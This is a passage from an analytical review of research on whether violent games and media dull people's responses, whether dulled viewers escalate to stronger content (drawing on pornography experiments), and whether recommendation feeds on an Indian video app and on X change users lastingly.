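Other experiments found less evidence of dulling. Miedzobrodzka and colleagues also summarize Goodson and colleagues (2021), who found no change in the P3 after ten minutes of violent play and no difference between experienced players and novices. In *Hostile and Hardened?* (2008), 42 men played either a high-violence or a low-violence version of the same shooting game for 20 minutes. The two groups reported similar feelings about unpleasant and aggressive pictures, but the men who had played the more violent version showed a weaker skin conductance response to unpleasant pictures and a stronger one to aggressive pictures.

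Critics can accept that short-term effects exist. Lukas Lengersdorff, Claus Lamm and colleagues argue in *Neuroimaging and behavioral evidence that violent video games exert no negative effect* that violent play may act as a stressor whose effects on hormones, mood and attention can last for minutes or hours. A player still tense from a firefight may react less to a photograph of a cut finger, but react normally the next morning.

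Researchers who believe in lasting desensitization reply that short-term effects add up. According to the general aggression model, the theory behind much of this work, each session pairs violence with enjoyment and so reduces the player's natural aversion to violence a little more. Some skeptics, including Drummond, Sauer and Ferguson (2020), who examined the link between violent games and aggression in young people, accept that long-term effects remain plausible if short-term ones accumulate. To test this, researchers have to expose people repeatedly and measure their responses after the effects of the last session have worn off.

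### Boys aged 12 to 16

Psychologists have often suggested that teenagers are especially vulnerable to violent media because their empathy and emotional control are still developing. Miedzobrodzka and colleagues repeated their experiment with 56 boys from two schools in the Netherlands. The boys looked at the photographs of hands before and after playing *Call of Duty: Modern Warfare 3* for 40 minutes. The researchers obtained usable brain recordings from 50 of them.

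The P3 response to painful photographs did not change, but a later signal, the late positive potential, fell. A drop at least that large would occur by chance about 3 percent of the time. The drop for harmless photographs was not statistically significant. Miedzobrodzka and colleagues interpret this as a possible sign of short-term desensitization, but they caution that the boys still responded much more strongly to the painful photographs than to the harmless ones.

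The results only weakly support even this cautious reading. If the game had dulled the boys' response to pain, the signal should have fallen more for painful photographs than for harmless ones. The test found almost no evidence of that difference (p = 0.90, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about nine times in ten). One drop can be statistically significant and another not, even when they are nearly the same size. None of the boys played a nonviolent game for comparison. The signal may also have fallen simply because the boys were bored or tired by the end of the two-hour procedure, as noted in the paper.

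Boys who played violent games more did not have weaker brain responses to painful photographs either. The boys played these games for an average of nine and a half hours a week, and only six had never played them, which made a difference between players and non-players hard to detect. A Science in Poland article on Miedzobrodzka's research states that adolescents who played for more than eight hours a week had a reduced response before the session. The earlier study found that pattern in young men, but the boys did not show it.

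One exploratory result is more relevant to feeds. Boys who saw more antisocial behavior across all media, including television and online video, had a smaller P3 to painful photographs before they played the game. This link disappeared after the game, and a follow-up test did not confirm that exposure affected how the P3 changed. The result only just reached significance, so it justifies little more than another test in a larger sample.

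### Weeks of play

In *The Myth of Blunted Gamers* (2018), Simone Kühn and colleagues point out that earlier brain-imaging studies compared habitual players with other people, and that the two groups may have differed before either played a game. They tried to measure lasting effects directly by asking people who did not play games to play the violent *Grand Theft Auto V* for 30 minutes a day over two months. They found no significant effect on empathy for pain or on the related brain activity.

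Lengersdorff and colleagues share Kühn's doubts about desensitization but found four weaknesses in this experiment. The comparison group played a very different game, so the groups differed in more than violence. The experimenters did not control how much participants played. *Grand Theft Auto V* lets players spend long periods driving around without hurting anyone, so some may have seen little violence. Finally, a non-significant result does not show that there was no effect.

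Their own experiment addressed each point. They recruited 89 men aged 18 to 35 who had not played a violent game for at least a year, and randomly assigned them to one of two versions of *Grand Theft Auto V*. One group had to kill as many characters as possible, while the other had to photograph characters in a version without violence. The men played for seven hours over two weeks, and those in the violent group killed an average of 2,845 characters each.

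Before and after these two weeks, each man lay in a brain scanner while another man, who was secretly working with the researchers, received painful and painless electric shocks. Participants rated how painful the shocks were for the other man and how unpleasant it was to witness them. They believed that a person nearby was in pain, so the test came closer to real suffering than a film clip does.

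The researchers used Bayes factors to compare two explanations of the ratings, one in which violent play reduces empathy and one in which it has no effect. A Bayes factor is how many times more likely the data are under one explanation than under the other. The ratings of unpleasantness were 7.7 times more likely if violent play had no effect than if it reduced empathy. The ratings of the other man's pain were 3.1 times more likely if it had no effect, just above the threshold of 3 that the researchers set for counting a result as evidence.

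The violent group's empathy did fall slightly relative to the other group's. The paper puts the fall at 1.56 points out of 100 for pain and 0.9 for unpleasantness, but these figures seem to be too small by a factor of four. The model codes group, session and type of shock as −1 or 1 each. The fall is a difference between the groups in the change between sessions in the gap between painful and harmless shocks, so each of the three steps doubles the coefficient:

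fall in pain ratings = 2 × 2 × 2 × 0.78 = 6.2 points.

The same calculation gives 3.6 points for unpleasantness. Both estimates are still only about a tenth of the gap between painful and harmless shocks, and the error does not affect the Bayes factors. But the 95 percent intervals include falls of up to 15 points for pain and 11 for unpleasantness, so the experiment favors no effect on empathy but does not rule out a moderate one.

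The experiment also tested reactions to violent pictures, which matter more for escalation. The men who had played the violent game rated these pictures as slightly *more* unpleasant than the others did. The data were 6.6 times more likely if the game had no effect than if it dulled the response. This is evidence against desensitization, but it comes from one of the experiment's less sensitive tests. The men saw the pictures only after the two weeks, so there were no earlier ratings for comparison.

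The researchers simulated how often each test would reach the right answer if violent play really did reduce reactions by a modest amount, 0.3 standard deviations. (A standard deviation measures how widely people's scores spread around the average.)

| Measure | Test finds the effect | Test wrongly favors no effect | Test is inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpleasantness of seeing another's pain | 85% | 0% | 14% |
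| Rating of another's pain | 46% | 6% | 48% |
| Unpleasantness of violent pictures | 25% | 18% | 57% |
| Brain response to another's pain | 14% | 30% | 56% |

The experiment is therefore much more informative about empathy than about dulling to screen violence. The brain scans add little, because a man's brain response in the first session gave practically no information about his response in the second. Lengersdorff and colleagues say they would not find the scans convincing on their own.

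Seven hours may also be too little exposure to test desensitization. Habitual players may spend 16 hours on games in two weeks, and keep it up for years. Lengersdorff accepts this, and told PsyPost in *Brain imaging study challenges long held beliefs about negative effects* that researchers are "still far away" from showing that violent games have no negative effect on empathy. He suggested that any lasting harm would need far more exposure or would occur only in vulnerable people. Roy and Coll's (2024) commentary on the experiment, *Exploring the impact of violence in video games*, likewise limits the result to inexperienced male players.

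If seven hours of killing characters is too little to test the theory, as the objection holds, then the weaker reactions that Carnagey and colleagues found after 20 minutes cannot be a lasting change. They are better explained as a temporary state, and evidence for lasting desensitization would have to come from people who have played or watched for years.

### People with years of exposure

Studies of habitual players of violent games conflict, and the method seems to matter. Miedzobrodzka and colleagues note that most recordings of electrical brain activity in adults have found weaker responses in these players. The more recent brain-scanning studies have mostly found no difference. Gao, Pan and colleagues (2017), in *Long-Time Exposure to Violent Video Games Does Not Show Desensitization on Empathy*, scanned 18 players of violent games and 17 other people as they viewed painful and harmless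 scenes. The groups' brain responses to other people's pain did not differ significantly, and Gao and colleagues inferred that researchers had overrated desensitization. Szycik, Mohammadi and colleagues (2017), in *Lack of Evidence That Neural Empathic Responses Are Blunted in Excessive Users*, compared 15 very heavy players with people of similar age and education and found no sign of blunted empathy.

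Studies with groups this small would usually miss an effect of a plausible size. If habitual players' reactions were 0.4 standard deviations weaker, a simple comparison of 18 people with 17 would detect the difference only about one time in five. The chance is even lower if other laboratories' scans are as unreliable as those in the Vienna experiment, which had near-zero reliability. These null results are therefore weak evidence against dulling. The positive results don't show whether violent games changed the players or whether the players like the games because violence bothers them less.

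The most recent of these studies, *Habitual violent media exposure does not bias facial emotional processing* (Ubaradka and Khanganba, 2025), tested 54 students in India. Half had played violent games for at least two hours a day over the past year. The other half did not play games but watched violent films and shows for at least two hours a day. Photographs of faces appeared for one second each, and the students pressed a key when they saw a particular emotion.

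People normally recognize happy faces most easily, and some theories predict that violent media reduce this advantage by making people alert to hostility. Both groups still recognized happy faces best, responding correctly to 93 percent of them, compared with about 80 percent of angry faces and 66 percent of fearful ones. The gamers were also more accurate overall, at 84 percent versus 78 percent for the other group.

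But everyone in the study was a heavy user of violent media. Without a group that rarely saw any, Ubaradka and Khanganba could not tell whether such exposure had lowered everyone's scores. Someone could also become indifferent to frightened people and still recognize the fear in their faces. The study is some evidence against the idea that violent media make people misread happy faces, but it provides little evidence about whether repeated exposure dulls the response to violence.

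### The pooled evidence

Researchers often combine conflicting studies in a meta-analysis, which averages their results and gives larger studies more weight. Craig Anderson and colleagues published the best-known meta-analysis on violent games in 2010. According to Lengersdorff and colleagues, it found a correlation of 0.194 between exposure to violent games and an outcome that combined lower empathy with desensitization. This corresponds to a difference of about 0.4 standard deviations between groups in an experiment.

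A correlation runs from −1 to 1, and its square gives the share of variance explained:

0.194² = 0.038, or about 4 percent.

With a correlation of 0.194, differences in how much people play account for about 4 percent of the variation in how strongly they react. This is a statistical association and does not mean that playing causes the difference. If people were divided into a heavier-playing half and a lighter-playing half, and scores followed the usual bell curve, about 56 percent of the heavier players would have below-average reactions, compared with 44 percent of the lighter players.

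So the average effect is too small to reveal much about any one person. It could still matter across a population, as Lengersdorff and colleagues accept, because so many people play these games. But the average combines empathy with desensitization by pooling film ratings, brain signals and questionnaires about sympathy. It therefore can't show whether people react less to violence on a screen, to real suffering or to both, which is the most important distinction here.

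An American Psychological Association task force reported on violent video games in 2015. It searched for studies published from 2009 to 2013, scored their quality and pooled those it considered most useful. It found that exposure to violent games was associated with more desensitization, less empathy and more aggression. It did not find enough evidence to link the games to crime. *Prospective Associations Between Preschool Exposure to Violent Televiewing and Externalizing Behavior* (2025), a study that supports concern about violent media, notes that the task force's estimates agreed with those of earlier meta-analyses and treats this as a sign that the evidence is stable.

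Critics reply that estimates can agree because they share the same flaws. The psychologist Christopher Ferguson has made this case for years, and the Association for Psychological Science's *Violent Video Games and Aggression* quotes him as saying that well-designed studies "almost never find evidence for negative, violent effects". In *Reexamining the Findings of the American Psychological Association's 2015 Task Force* (2020), Ferguson, Copenhaver and Markey tried to reproduce the APA's meta-analysis but had difficulty, because it included some studies that did not seem to contain relevant data and left out many others that were available.

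In their own analysis, leading skeptics found negligible links between violent games and aggressive behavior, small links with aggressive thoughts and feelings, and stronger links with desensitization. The desensitization result is notable because they had no wish to find it. It also makes sense, because seeing violent images affects how people react to those images much more directly than it affects whether they hit someone, so a person could grow used to violence on a screen without becoming more violent.

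But Ferguson and colleagues also concluded that weak methods and researchers' expectations had inflated the effects, especially in experiments. Expectations can affect results when participants guess the purpose of a study, or when researchers choose the analysis that gives the result they expected. If such problems accounted for half of the 2010 correlation, exposure would explain about 1 percent of the variance instead of 4.

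### Studies that never appear

Publication bias occurs when studies that find an effect are more likely to be published than studies that do not. It can inflate a pooled estimate even if every study was conducted honestly. Suppose that violent games reduce people's reactions by only 0.2 standard deviations, and that many laboratories each test this with 25 people per group. In samples that small, a difference must be at least 0.57 standard deviations to be statistically significant. About one experiment in ten would reach that threshold by chance. If journals published only those experiments, every published estimate would be at least nearly three times the true effect, and a meta-analysis would average these inflated estimates.

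Joseph Hilgard and colleagues reanalyzed Anderson's data with corrections for publication bias. According to Ubaradka and Khanganba, this reduced the effects in laboratory experiments to a trivial size. But the reanalysis covered short-term effects on feelings and behavior, so it doesn't give a corrected estimate for desensitization. Drummond and colleagues also describe publication bias in experiments on violent games, but they discuss aggression rather than desensitization. Research on desensitization probably has the same problem, since much of it is by the same researchers and uses samples of similar size, but it is less clear how much its estimates should shrink.

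Anderson's meta-analysis and the APA's review also came too early to include the experiments by Kühn, Lengersdorff and their colleagues, which are the best tests of lasting effects. The experiments in both reviews usually measured people soon after they played, and the comparisons of habitual players could not establish cause. That research gives reasonable support for short-term dulling to screen violence, even after some allowance for bias. Lasting dulling to screen violence is possible, but the evidence so far comes mostly from comparing people who chose different media. The case that violent media cause lasting indifference to real suffering is weaker still, because the best experiment on that question provides some evidence against it.

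The evidence also applies only partly to feeds, since much of it concerns games, and people only watch a feed. Ubaradka and Khanganba describe a long disagreement over whether playing or watching has the greater effect. Some researchers think playing does, because players choose and rehearse violent acts. Others have argued that films affect people more, because the violence in games looks less real. A feed that shows footage of actual fights and accidents might dull viewers more than games or films do, or might keep upsetting them because they know it is real.

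Researchers still disagree about how to measure exposure and empathy. In 2024 David Lacko and colleagues published a longitudinal study of violent games, aggression and empathy, which Teng and Bushman challenged in 2026. They objected, among other things, that the study scored each participant by the most violent of up to three games they played. The reply, *Analytical Robustness and Competing Interpretations in Violent Video Game Research*, concedes that the objection is reasonable but argues that the alternatives also have drawbacks. The researchers had not recorded time spent on each game, so weighting the scores by frequency of play would have mixed up violent content with gaming in general. The reply also cites meta-analyses in which empathy explains only about 1 percent of the variation in aggression, so even a real loss of empathy might have little effect on aggressive behavior.

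A newer meta-analysis could help, particularly if it separates reactions to screen violence from reactions to real suffering. Utrecht University lists one, *The Relationship Between Violent Video Game Exposure and Desensitization-Related Outcomes* (2025), as a poster at a conference in Duisburg in September 2025. It does not appear to have been published as a paper.

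## Do people with a dulled response seek stronger content?

A viewer who no longer flinches at fight scenes might look for harsher ones, put on a comedy or turn the screen off. Habituation alone does not determine which the viewer will do.

Researchers have studied this question much less than the dulling itself. The most direct experiments concern pornography, but research on violence shows why the answer isn't obvious.

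### Choosing violence and enjoying it

Two meta-analyses do not support the simplest explanation for seeking stronger violence, which is that people enjoy it more. *Reconceptualizing Attraction to Media Violence* (Weaver, 2006) analyzed what people choose to watch separately from what they enjoy. It found that violence had no effect on what people chose and significantly reduced their enjoyment. *(Why) Do You Like Scary Movies?*, a review of research on horror films, summarizes Weaver's 2011 meta-analysis on the same question as finding that choosing more violent media reduces people's enjoyment of the content.

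Weaver's *The Role of Graphic and Sanitized Violence* reports an experiment in which more than 400 people each watched one of five television programs in a graphic, sanitized or nonviolent version. Viewers enjoyed the nonviolent versions most, even if they were aggressive or thrill-seeking. However, this result appeared only after a statistical adjustment for how much action viewers thought they had seen. Violent programs usually contain more action, so people may still enjoy them more in practice.

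People may also choose violence that they don't enjoy. Pacific Standard's *Television Violence Enticing, But Not Satisfying* describes an experiment by Weaver and Matthew Kobach with 191 students. Each student read descriptions of four episodes of dramas such as *The Sopranos*, with the violence spelled out in two of the descriptions, and picked one to watch. The researchers randomly showed them either the original episode or a version without the violent scenes. Students picked the violent descriptions more often but enjoyed the nonviolent versions more, even when they had picked a violent description. The nonviolent versions were nearly five minutes shorter, so their faster pace may have made them more enjoyable.

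A feed would favor the violent descriptions if it ranked these episodes by predicted clicks, and the nonviolent cuts if it ranked them by later enjoyment. But the experiment doesn't show escalation, because each student chose only once and nobody had been watching violence beforehand.

*Choosing and enjoying violence in narratives* (Lagrange, Hiskes and colleagues, 2019) came closer to testing escalation. In the study, 507 people read a short story about a quarrel and decided twice in a row what one character would do. They first chose between no violence, mild violence such as a slap, and severe violence, and then between severe violence and a peaceful ending. Only 37 people moved up to severe violence, while 131 went from some violence to none.

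Of the 119 people who started with mild violence, 26 (22 percent) went on to severe violence, compared with 11 of the 294 (4 percent) who started peacefully. People who chose mild violence probably had more taste for violence to begin with, which could explain the gap without escalation. They also couldn't choose mild violence again. And a story that takes a few minutes to read is too short to dull anyone's response much.

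The people who chose severe violence twice were the most satisfied with their stories, at 7.1 out of 10. But when readers had no choice about the plot, they found the more violent stories less satisfying. Lagrange and colleagues suggest that being in control makes violence enjoyable. If so, the result may apply better to games than to feeds, whose users can skip a clip but can't decide what happens in it.

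### Aggressive teenagers and violent media

Violent media could also change people in ways that lead them to seek more of it. *Violent Media Content and Aggressiveness in Adolescents* (Slater, Henry and colleagues, 2003) describes a downward spiral in which aggressive teenagers choose violent media, become more aggressive as a result, and then choose more of it. The researchers surveyed 2,550 students from 20 American middle schools up to four times over two years, asking how often they watched action films, played shooting games and visited websites that described or recommended violence.

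They found only half of the spiral over time. Students who used more violent media than usual were slightly more aggressive at the next survey. One extra point on the five-point scale of media use predicted an extra 0.034 points on the four-point scale of aggressiveness. More aggressive students used more violent media throughout, but the link from aggressiveness to later use disappeared once the researchers accounted for each student's average aggressiveness. A student who became more aggressive than usual did not use more violent media at the next survey.

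Slater and colleagues still consider their model largely supported, because aggressiveness and violent media use rose together within the same survey. But that can't show which came first. Escalation depends on aggressiveness increasing later use of violent media, and they found no lasting effect in that direction.

Even a complete spiral would not have shown that dulled viewers seek stronger content, because aggressiveness is not a dulled response and the survey asked how often students used violent media, not how violent it was. Their use rose over the two years, from 2.67 to 2.85 on the five-point scale, but they may have been watching more films and playing more games overall as they grew up. The survey did not measure their total use of films or games.

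### Experiments with pornography

The experiments with pornography measured both whether people's responses dulled and whether they were interested in more material. In *Pornography* (*American Journal of Psychiatry*, 1971), 23 young men spent 90 minutes a day for three weeks watching pornographic films and reading pornographic material, while nine other men served as controls. The 23 men lost interest, and their physical arousal declined. They reported being bored by pornography at the end of the three weeks and again eight weeks later, which suggests satiation rather than escalation.

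*Effects of Prolonged Consumption of Pornography* (Zillmann, 1986) describes the design in more detail, though it gives the session length as 30 minutes instead of 90. For the first ten sessions, the men could choose between pornographic and other material. For the next three, the researchers replaced the pornography with new items, but the men's interest did not return to its original level. This suggests they had tired of more than the particular films they had seen. But Zillmann doesn't indicate that the new items were stronger, so the experiment didn't test whether the men would have moved on to stronger material.

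Zillmann doubts that the men were bored. They had few films, so they may have run out of new ones, and they recorded their own choices, so they may have hidden their interest. Zillmann does accept the physical results, which showed only partial recovery after eight weeks.

Zillmann also argues that pornography's commercial success disproves the idea that viewers grow bored with it. This objection is weaker, because an industry can thrive even if its customers get bored, as long as new ones replace them or the old ones come back for something different.

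Zillmann and Jennings Bryant controlled exposure more strictly. In an experiment they published in the early 1980s, men and women came to six weekly sessions and watched six short films each time. All six films were pornographic for one group, three were for another, and none were for a control group. A week after the last session, the researchers measured everyone's reactions to new films.

The people who had seen the most pornography had a weaker blood pressure response to new films of the same kind. Their response to milder films was partly dulled, but their response to less common kinds of pornography was not. Heavy exposure also reduced repulsion. It did not make people enjoy the familiar kind more, but the heavily exposed group rated the less common kinds more favorably than the control group did.

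This pattern gives people a reason to escalate, because familiar material has lost some of its effect while less common material has kept its effect and become less off-putting. In *Shifting Preferences in Pornography Consumption* (1986), Zillmann and Bryant tested whether people do escalate. They showed students and other adults either common pornography or unrelated films for an hour a week over six weeks. Two weeks later, the participants could choose what to watch in private from neutral, common and less common material. Those who had watched common pornography showed little interest in more of it and tended to choose the less common kind. The shift was strongest among men who were not students and much weaker among women.

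This is the best evidence that people with a dulled response may seek something stronger. The two groups chose from the same options, and the two-week gap makes it unlikely that tiredness explains the difference. The finding need not contradict the three-week study, since people may tire of one kind of material and then try another kind if they can get it.

But the experiment does not separate strength from novelty. The less common material was probably more intense, but it also differed from what people had been watching for six weeks. If they wanted variety, something mild but unfamiliar might have appealed just as much. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to offer pornography that was equally unfamiliar but no stronger than what people had already watched.

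The researchers also decided what people watched during the six weeks. Outside a laboratory, someone who grew bored after two weeks could stop, and would never reach the point when the researchers measured choice. Many of the non-students withdrew when they learned what the study involved, so those who stayed do not represent adults in general, as Zillmann acknowledges. A single private viewing may also show curiosity more than a lasting preference.

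### What adult users report

Many adults say that their pornography use has escalated. Ince, Fontenelle and colleagues (2023), in *Clarifying and extending our understanding of problematic pornography use*, asked 67 people who considered their own use a problem to describe their experience. Some said that their tastes had changed over time and that they had watched things they would once have found disgusting. They felt distressed by this and did not describe it as curiosity. Viewing records would not show this conflict between their behavior and their judgment.

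The study can't show how common escalation is. The researchers recruited partly from online recovery communities, where members may learn to tell their stories in terms of addiction and tolerance. They also excluded 74 people who reported no negative consequences, more than they kept. This made sense for a study of problematic use, but it removed many of the people least likely to have escalated in a way that bothered them.

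Studying only problem users can make escalation look much more common than it is among all users. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 users escalate, and that half of them develop a problem, compared with 5 percent of the 900 who do not escalate. There would then be 50 problem users who escalated and 45 who did not, so 53 percent of problem users would have escalated, compared with 10 percent of all users.

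*Problematic pornography use and novel patterns of escalating use* (Ince, Albertella and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of a broader group, 1,356 American and 944 British men who had used pornography in the past year. The advertisement for the survey did not mention problematic use. Men who reported moving to more extreme material also tended to report needing more of it, as tolerance would predict.

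But the survey's one question about extreme material asked whether people had gradually moved to it *because* what they watched before had become less satisfying. The question assumes the explanation researchers need to test, so a man who moved to extreme material out of curiosity has no good way to answer. The men also answered only once, so the survey relied on their memory of how their tastes had changed. Someone who now feels out of control may remember a greater change than a diary would have shown.

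### Following the same people

Researchers can avoid relying on memory by questioning the same people repeatedly. In *Testing the content progression thesis*, Landripet, Buško and Štulhofer (2019) surveyed 248 male high school students in and around Zagreb up to five times over two years. The students were 16 on average at the start. The surveys asked how often they used pornography and whether what they usually watched showed someone being coerced or in pain.

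The share who said it did fell from 8.1 percent in the first survey to a low of 4.6 percent in the fourth, while overall use rose slightly. Students whose use grew faster were not significantly more likely to move toward violent or coercive material. Both findings are evidence against steady escalation.

But 8.1 percent of 248 is only about 20 students, so the study could easily have missed escalation in a small minority. The questions also covered only coercion and suffering, so they would have missed any shift toward other kinds of extreme material. Landripet and colleagues add that any progression might take longer than two years, and that they had found no study that directly followed such changes in adults.

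Escalation could also have been hidden if the students' judgments of what they saw changed. If they grew used to coercive scenes, as the men in the experiment by Linz and colleagues did to violent films, some may have stopped noticing the coercion and answered "no" about material they would earlier have described as coercive. Desensitization would then lower the measured preference. Researchers could check for this by having other people rate the material, though that would be difficult to do ethically with teenagers.

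In one result more consistent with escalation, students who used pornography more often at the start showed a smaller decline in their preference for violent or coercive material. Frequent use may have sustained the preference, or students with that preference may have used pornography more from the beginning. Landripet and colleagues conclude that the result neither supports nor refutes escalation.

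Averages may also hide people moving in opposite directions. In a Dutch study that Landripet and colleagues cite, Suzan Doornwaard and colleagues followed adolescents for 18 months. Use rose strongly among 22 percent of the boys, who had started close to zero, and fell among another 20 percent, who had started relatively high. The fall is consistent with satiation, but it could also be chance, since unusually high answers tend to be followed by lower ones.

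### Why rising supply does not show rising appetite

Films offer a longer record, and some kinds have become more violent. Brad Bushman and colleagues (2013) found that gun violence in films rated PG-13, an American rating that cautions parents of children under 13, had more than doubled since the rating began in the mid-1980s. Babak Fotouhi and colleagues (2025) analyzed the subtitles of English-language films from 1970 to 2020 and found that characters talked more and more about killing.

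What studios produce can change for reasons other than audiences growing used to violence and demanding more. PG-13 films could become more violent because studios cut violent films just enough to avoid a stricter rating, even if the total amount of violence people watch stays the same. Talk of killing could increase because studios make more crime films. The subtitles also don't show how graphic the scenes are.

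The audience may also change while each person's taste stays the same. If families stop going to the cinema and young men keep going, studios will have reason to make more violent films. And if violence attracts people to a film but doesn't make them enjoy it more, as in Weaver and Kobach's experiment, studios can profit from it even if viewers don't want more violence than before.

The trend also differs between media. Landripet and colleagues cite a study by Eran Shor and Kimberly Seida (2018), which found no consistent rise in violent videos on a major pornography site over about a decade. Access to pornography grew enormously during that time, so if escalation were common, one might expect violent videos to have become more common too. But the same caution applies, since uploads don't measure what individual viewers want.

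A dulled response can increase the supply of stronger content even if nobody wants it. Daniel Romer and colleagues (2014) showed 1,000 American parents a series of short violent or sexual scenes from popular films, in random order, and asked after each one how old a child should be to see the film. For violent scenes, the average answer fell from about 17 at the start to about 14 at the end.

The parents may have become desensitized, or they may have judged each scene by comparison with the ones before it. Either way, they became more permissive, which is different from wanting to see more violence themselves. If film raters become permissive in the same way, films with a given rating could grow more violent without any change in what audiences want. The same could happen on a platform whose moderators see hundreds of violent clips a day.

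### When dulling leads to escalation

We can use a simple model to work out when a dulled viewer would seek stronger content. The earlier toy model of a feed that follows its user assumed that people can't switch or leave. In this one, a viewer can watch familiar content, stronger content or something different, or stop watching, and chooses whichever is worth most to them at that moment.

Let D be how far familiar content has lost its effect, A the viewer's aversion to stronger content, and g the share of the dulling that carries over from familiar to stronger content. With invented numbers,

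value of familiar content = 6 − D,

value of stronger content = 8 − A − gD.

Different content is worth 5, and stopping is worth 4.

| Situation | Familiar | Stronger | Different | Stopping | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No dulling (D = 0, A = 5) | 6 | 3 | 5 | 4 | Familiar |
| Dulled, still averse (D = 3, A = 5, g = 0) | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | Different |
| Dulled, less averse (D = 3, A = 2, g = 0) | 3 | 6 | 5 | 4 | Stronger |
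| Half the dulling carries over (D = 3, A = 2, g = 0.5) | 3 | 4.5 | 5 | 4 | Different |
| As above, but nothing different available | 3 | 4.5 | n/a | 4 | Stronger |
| All the dulling carries over, nothing different available (D = 3, A = 2, g = 1) | 3 | 3 | n/a | 4 | Stopping |

The same loss of response to familiar content can lead the viewer to escalate, switch or stop. With these numbers, the viewer escalates only if their aversion to stronger content has fallen and either stronger content has kept its effect or nothing different is available. The results of Zillmann and Bryant's first experiment were close to the third row. Participants' repulsion fell, and their response to less common material did not dull.

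Pornography may be unusually prone to escalation because people mostly use it for one effect, sexual arousal. A comedy is a poor substitute for that, but it can satisfy someone who is tired of fight scenes and wants an entertaining evening. Most viewers may also value stronger violence at less than the 8 in the model, since people generally enjoyed programs more without violence. Findings about pornography may therefore overstate how readily people escalate with other content.

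If the time between sessions is long enough for a viewer's response to familiar content to recover, the viewer can return to it without needing anything stronger. Escalation is also easier in small steps, because people are likely to feel less aversion to slightly stronger content than to something far more extreme.

Finally, people choose before they know how much they will enjoy something. If they overestimate how much they will like stronger content, they may choose it even when they would have enjoyed something else more. The students in Weaver and Kobach's study seem to have made this mistake. People might learn from the disappointment and choose differently next time, unless the next description is just as enticing.

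## Do recommendation feeds change users in ways that last?

In the experiments with films and pornography, researchers chose what people watched. To learn how a working feed affects people who can close the app at any time, researchers have to change the feed itself. Two large experiments that did this seem to conflict. On an Indian video app, people seemed to stay interested in hostile posts when the software stopped tailoring their feeds. On X, seven weeks of the algorithmic feed changed some political opinions and which accounts people followed.

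### A month of random posts in India

Aarushi Kalra, an economist at Oxford, worked with an app similar to TikTok that has about 200 million users, and gave it the pseudonym TipTop. From February 2023, the app showed about two million randomly chosen users random posts from everything available in their language. Six million others kept their personalized feeds. The users didn't know they were in an experiment. Kalra analyzed the first month for 231,814 active users who read Hindi.

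The main outcome was engagement with "toxic" posts, which Kalra identified with a Google tool that scores how likely a text is to drive someone out of a discussion. Most of the toxic political posts attacked India's Muslim minority. People with random feeds viewed 27 percent fewer toxic posts, or about 14 a month instead of 19, but they also spent 35 percent less time in the app. They shared 20 percent fewer toxic posts, but the chance that someone who saw a toxic post would share it rose by 18 percent. Kalra concludes that people seek out the posts they like even when the feed doesn't supply them.

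The higher sharing rate has other possible explanations. Someone might forward two hostile posts a week to a WhatsApp group, however many the feed shows them. They would share 20 percent of such posts if they saw ten a week and 29 percent if they saw seven, without having looked any harder. People with random feeds did use the search function more, but posts found by searching were far too rare to explain the result.

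Habituation could also explain this result. If a steady supply of hostile posts dulls people's response, the response should recover when they see fewer such posts, and they should be more likely to share each one. That would mean the personalized feed had been dulling its users' response. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

The effects differed with people's past viewing. Among the fifth of users whose feeds had been most toxic, those with personalized feeds saw 38 toxic posts in the month. Those given random feeds saw 49 percent fewer, but they also viewed 23 percent fewer posts of any kind and reported spending more time on other platforms. Among the fifth whose feeds had been least toxic, random feeds raised the number of toxic posts seen from 10 to 13, but people did not share more of them. This counts slightly against the idea that seeing toxic posts makes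 people want more of them, though three extra posts in a month is a very small increase.

Kalra also estimated how closely sharing follows the feed. If q is the toxic fraction of what a user sees, p the fraction that would match their taste, and s the toxic fraction of what they share, the model is

s = q^θ × p^(1 − θ).

θ measures how closely people's sharing follows their feed, from 0 (they follow only their own taste) to 1 (they share whatever mix the feed gives them). Kalra estimates θ at 0.16, so a 1 percent cut in toxic exposure lowers the toxic fraction of what people share by about 0.16 percent. Halving exposure would lower it by only about 10 percent.

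The model assumes that feeds don't change tastes, so this result can't be evidence that they don't. It sets p equal to the mix each person was sharing just before the experiment and keeps it fixed. The average account in the sample dated from 2022, so a typical user had already spent months on the personalized feed. If the feed had already given users a taste for hostile posts, p would include that taste as if it were their own.

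*Algorithmic Drivers of Online Behaviour* (Kalra 2026), a later version of the study, keeps the 27 percent drop in toxic posts viewed but attributes it mainly to interested users spending less time in the app. The 2025 figures suggest a more even split. People viewed 14 percent fewer posts overall, and the toxic share of those posts fell by about 15 percent (0.86 × 0.85 = 0.73). Either way, the drop is weak evidence on whether anyone's taste changed.

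### Seven weeks on X

In the summer of 2023, X let its users choose between an algorithmic feed and a chronological one that showed only posts from accounts they followed. For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) paid American users to stay on a randomly assigned feed for about seven weeks. Of the 4,965 who finished, about a quarter had been using the chronological feed beforehand and the rest the algorithmic one. The researchers could therefore measure the effects of switching the algorithm on and of switching it off.

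Switching on the algorithmic feed moved users' opinions to the right. Compared with people who stayed on the chronological feed, those who switched were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritize issues important to Republicans, such as immigration and crime. They were 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president favorably. On an index of all the policy and news questions, they moved 0.12 standard deviations to the right. Their party loyalties and their feelings toward the other party did not measurably change.

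Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect, and a rough calculation suggests that this difference isn't due to chance. If the algorithm's effect were fully reversible, switching it off should have moved the index back by about 0.12. Instead, the index moved an estimated 0.02 in the same direction as when the algorithm was switched on, with a margin of error of about 0.04.

Gauthier and colleagues attribute the difference to the accounts people follow. The algorithm showed more posts by political activists and far fewer by news organizations. Among people who switched to it, 11.7 percent ended up following at least one conservative account on the researchers' list, compared with 8.0 percent of those who stayed on the chronological feed. When people follow an activist they found through the algorithm, that activist's posts keep appearing in their chronological feed. In a small subsample,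 seven weeks with the algorithm increased the share of posts by conservative accounts in people's chronological feeds by 9 percentage points.

This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. The figures on followed accounts come from fewer than 300 people in each group, so the gap amounts to about ten people. More importantly, Gauthier and colleagues infer that the effect lasts by comparing people who had chosen different feeds before the experiment, not by turning the algorithmic feed on and then off for the same people. Those on the chronological feed were older and better educated, and had made an effort to avoid the default. The results held when the researchers adjusted for such differences, but they acknowledge that traits they couldn't measure, such as a desire for control, might make some people react differently.

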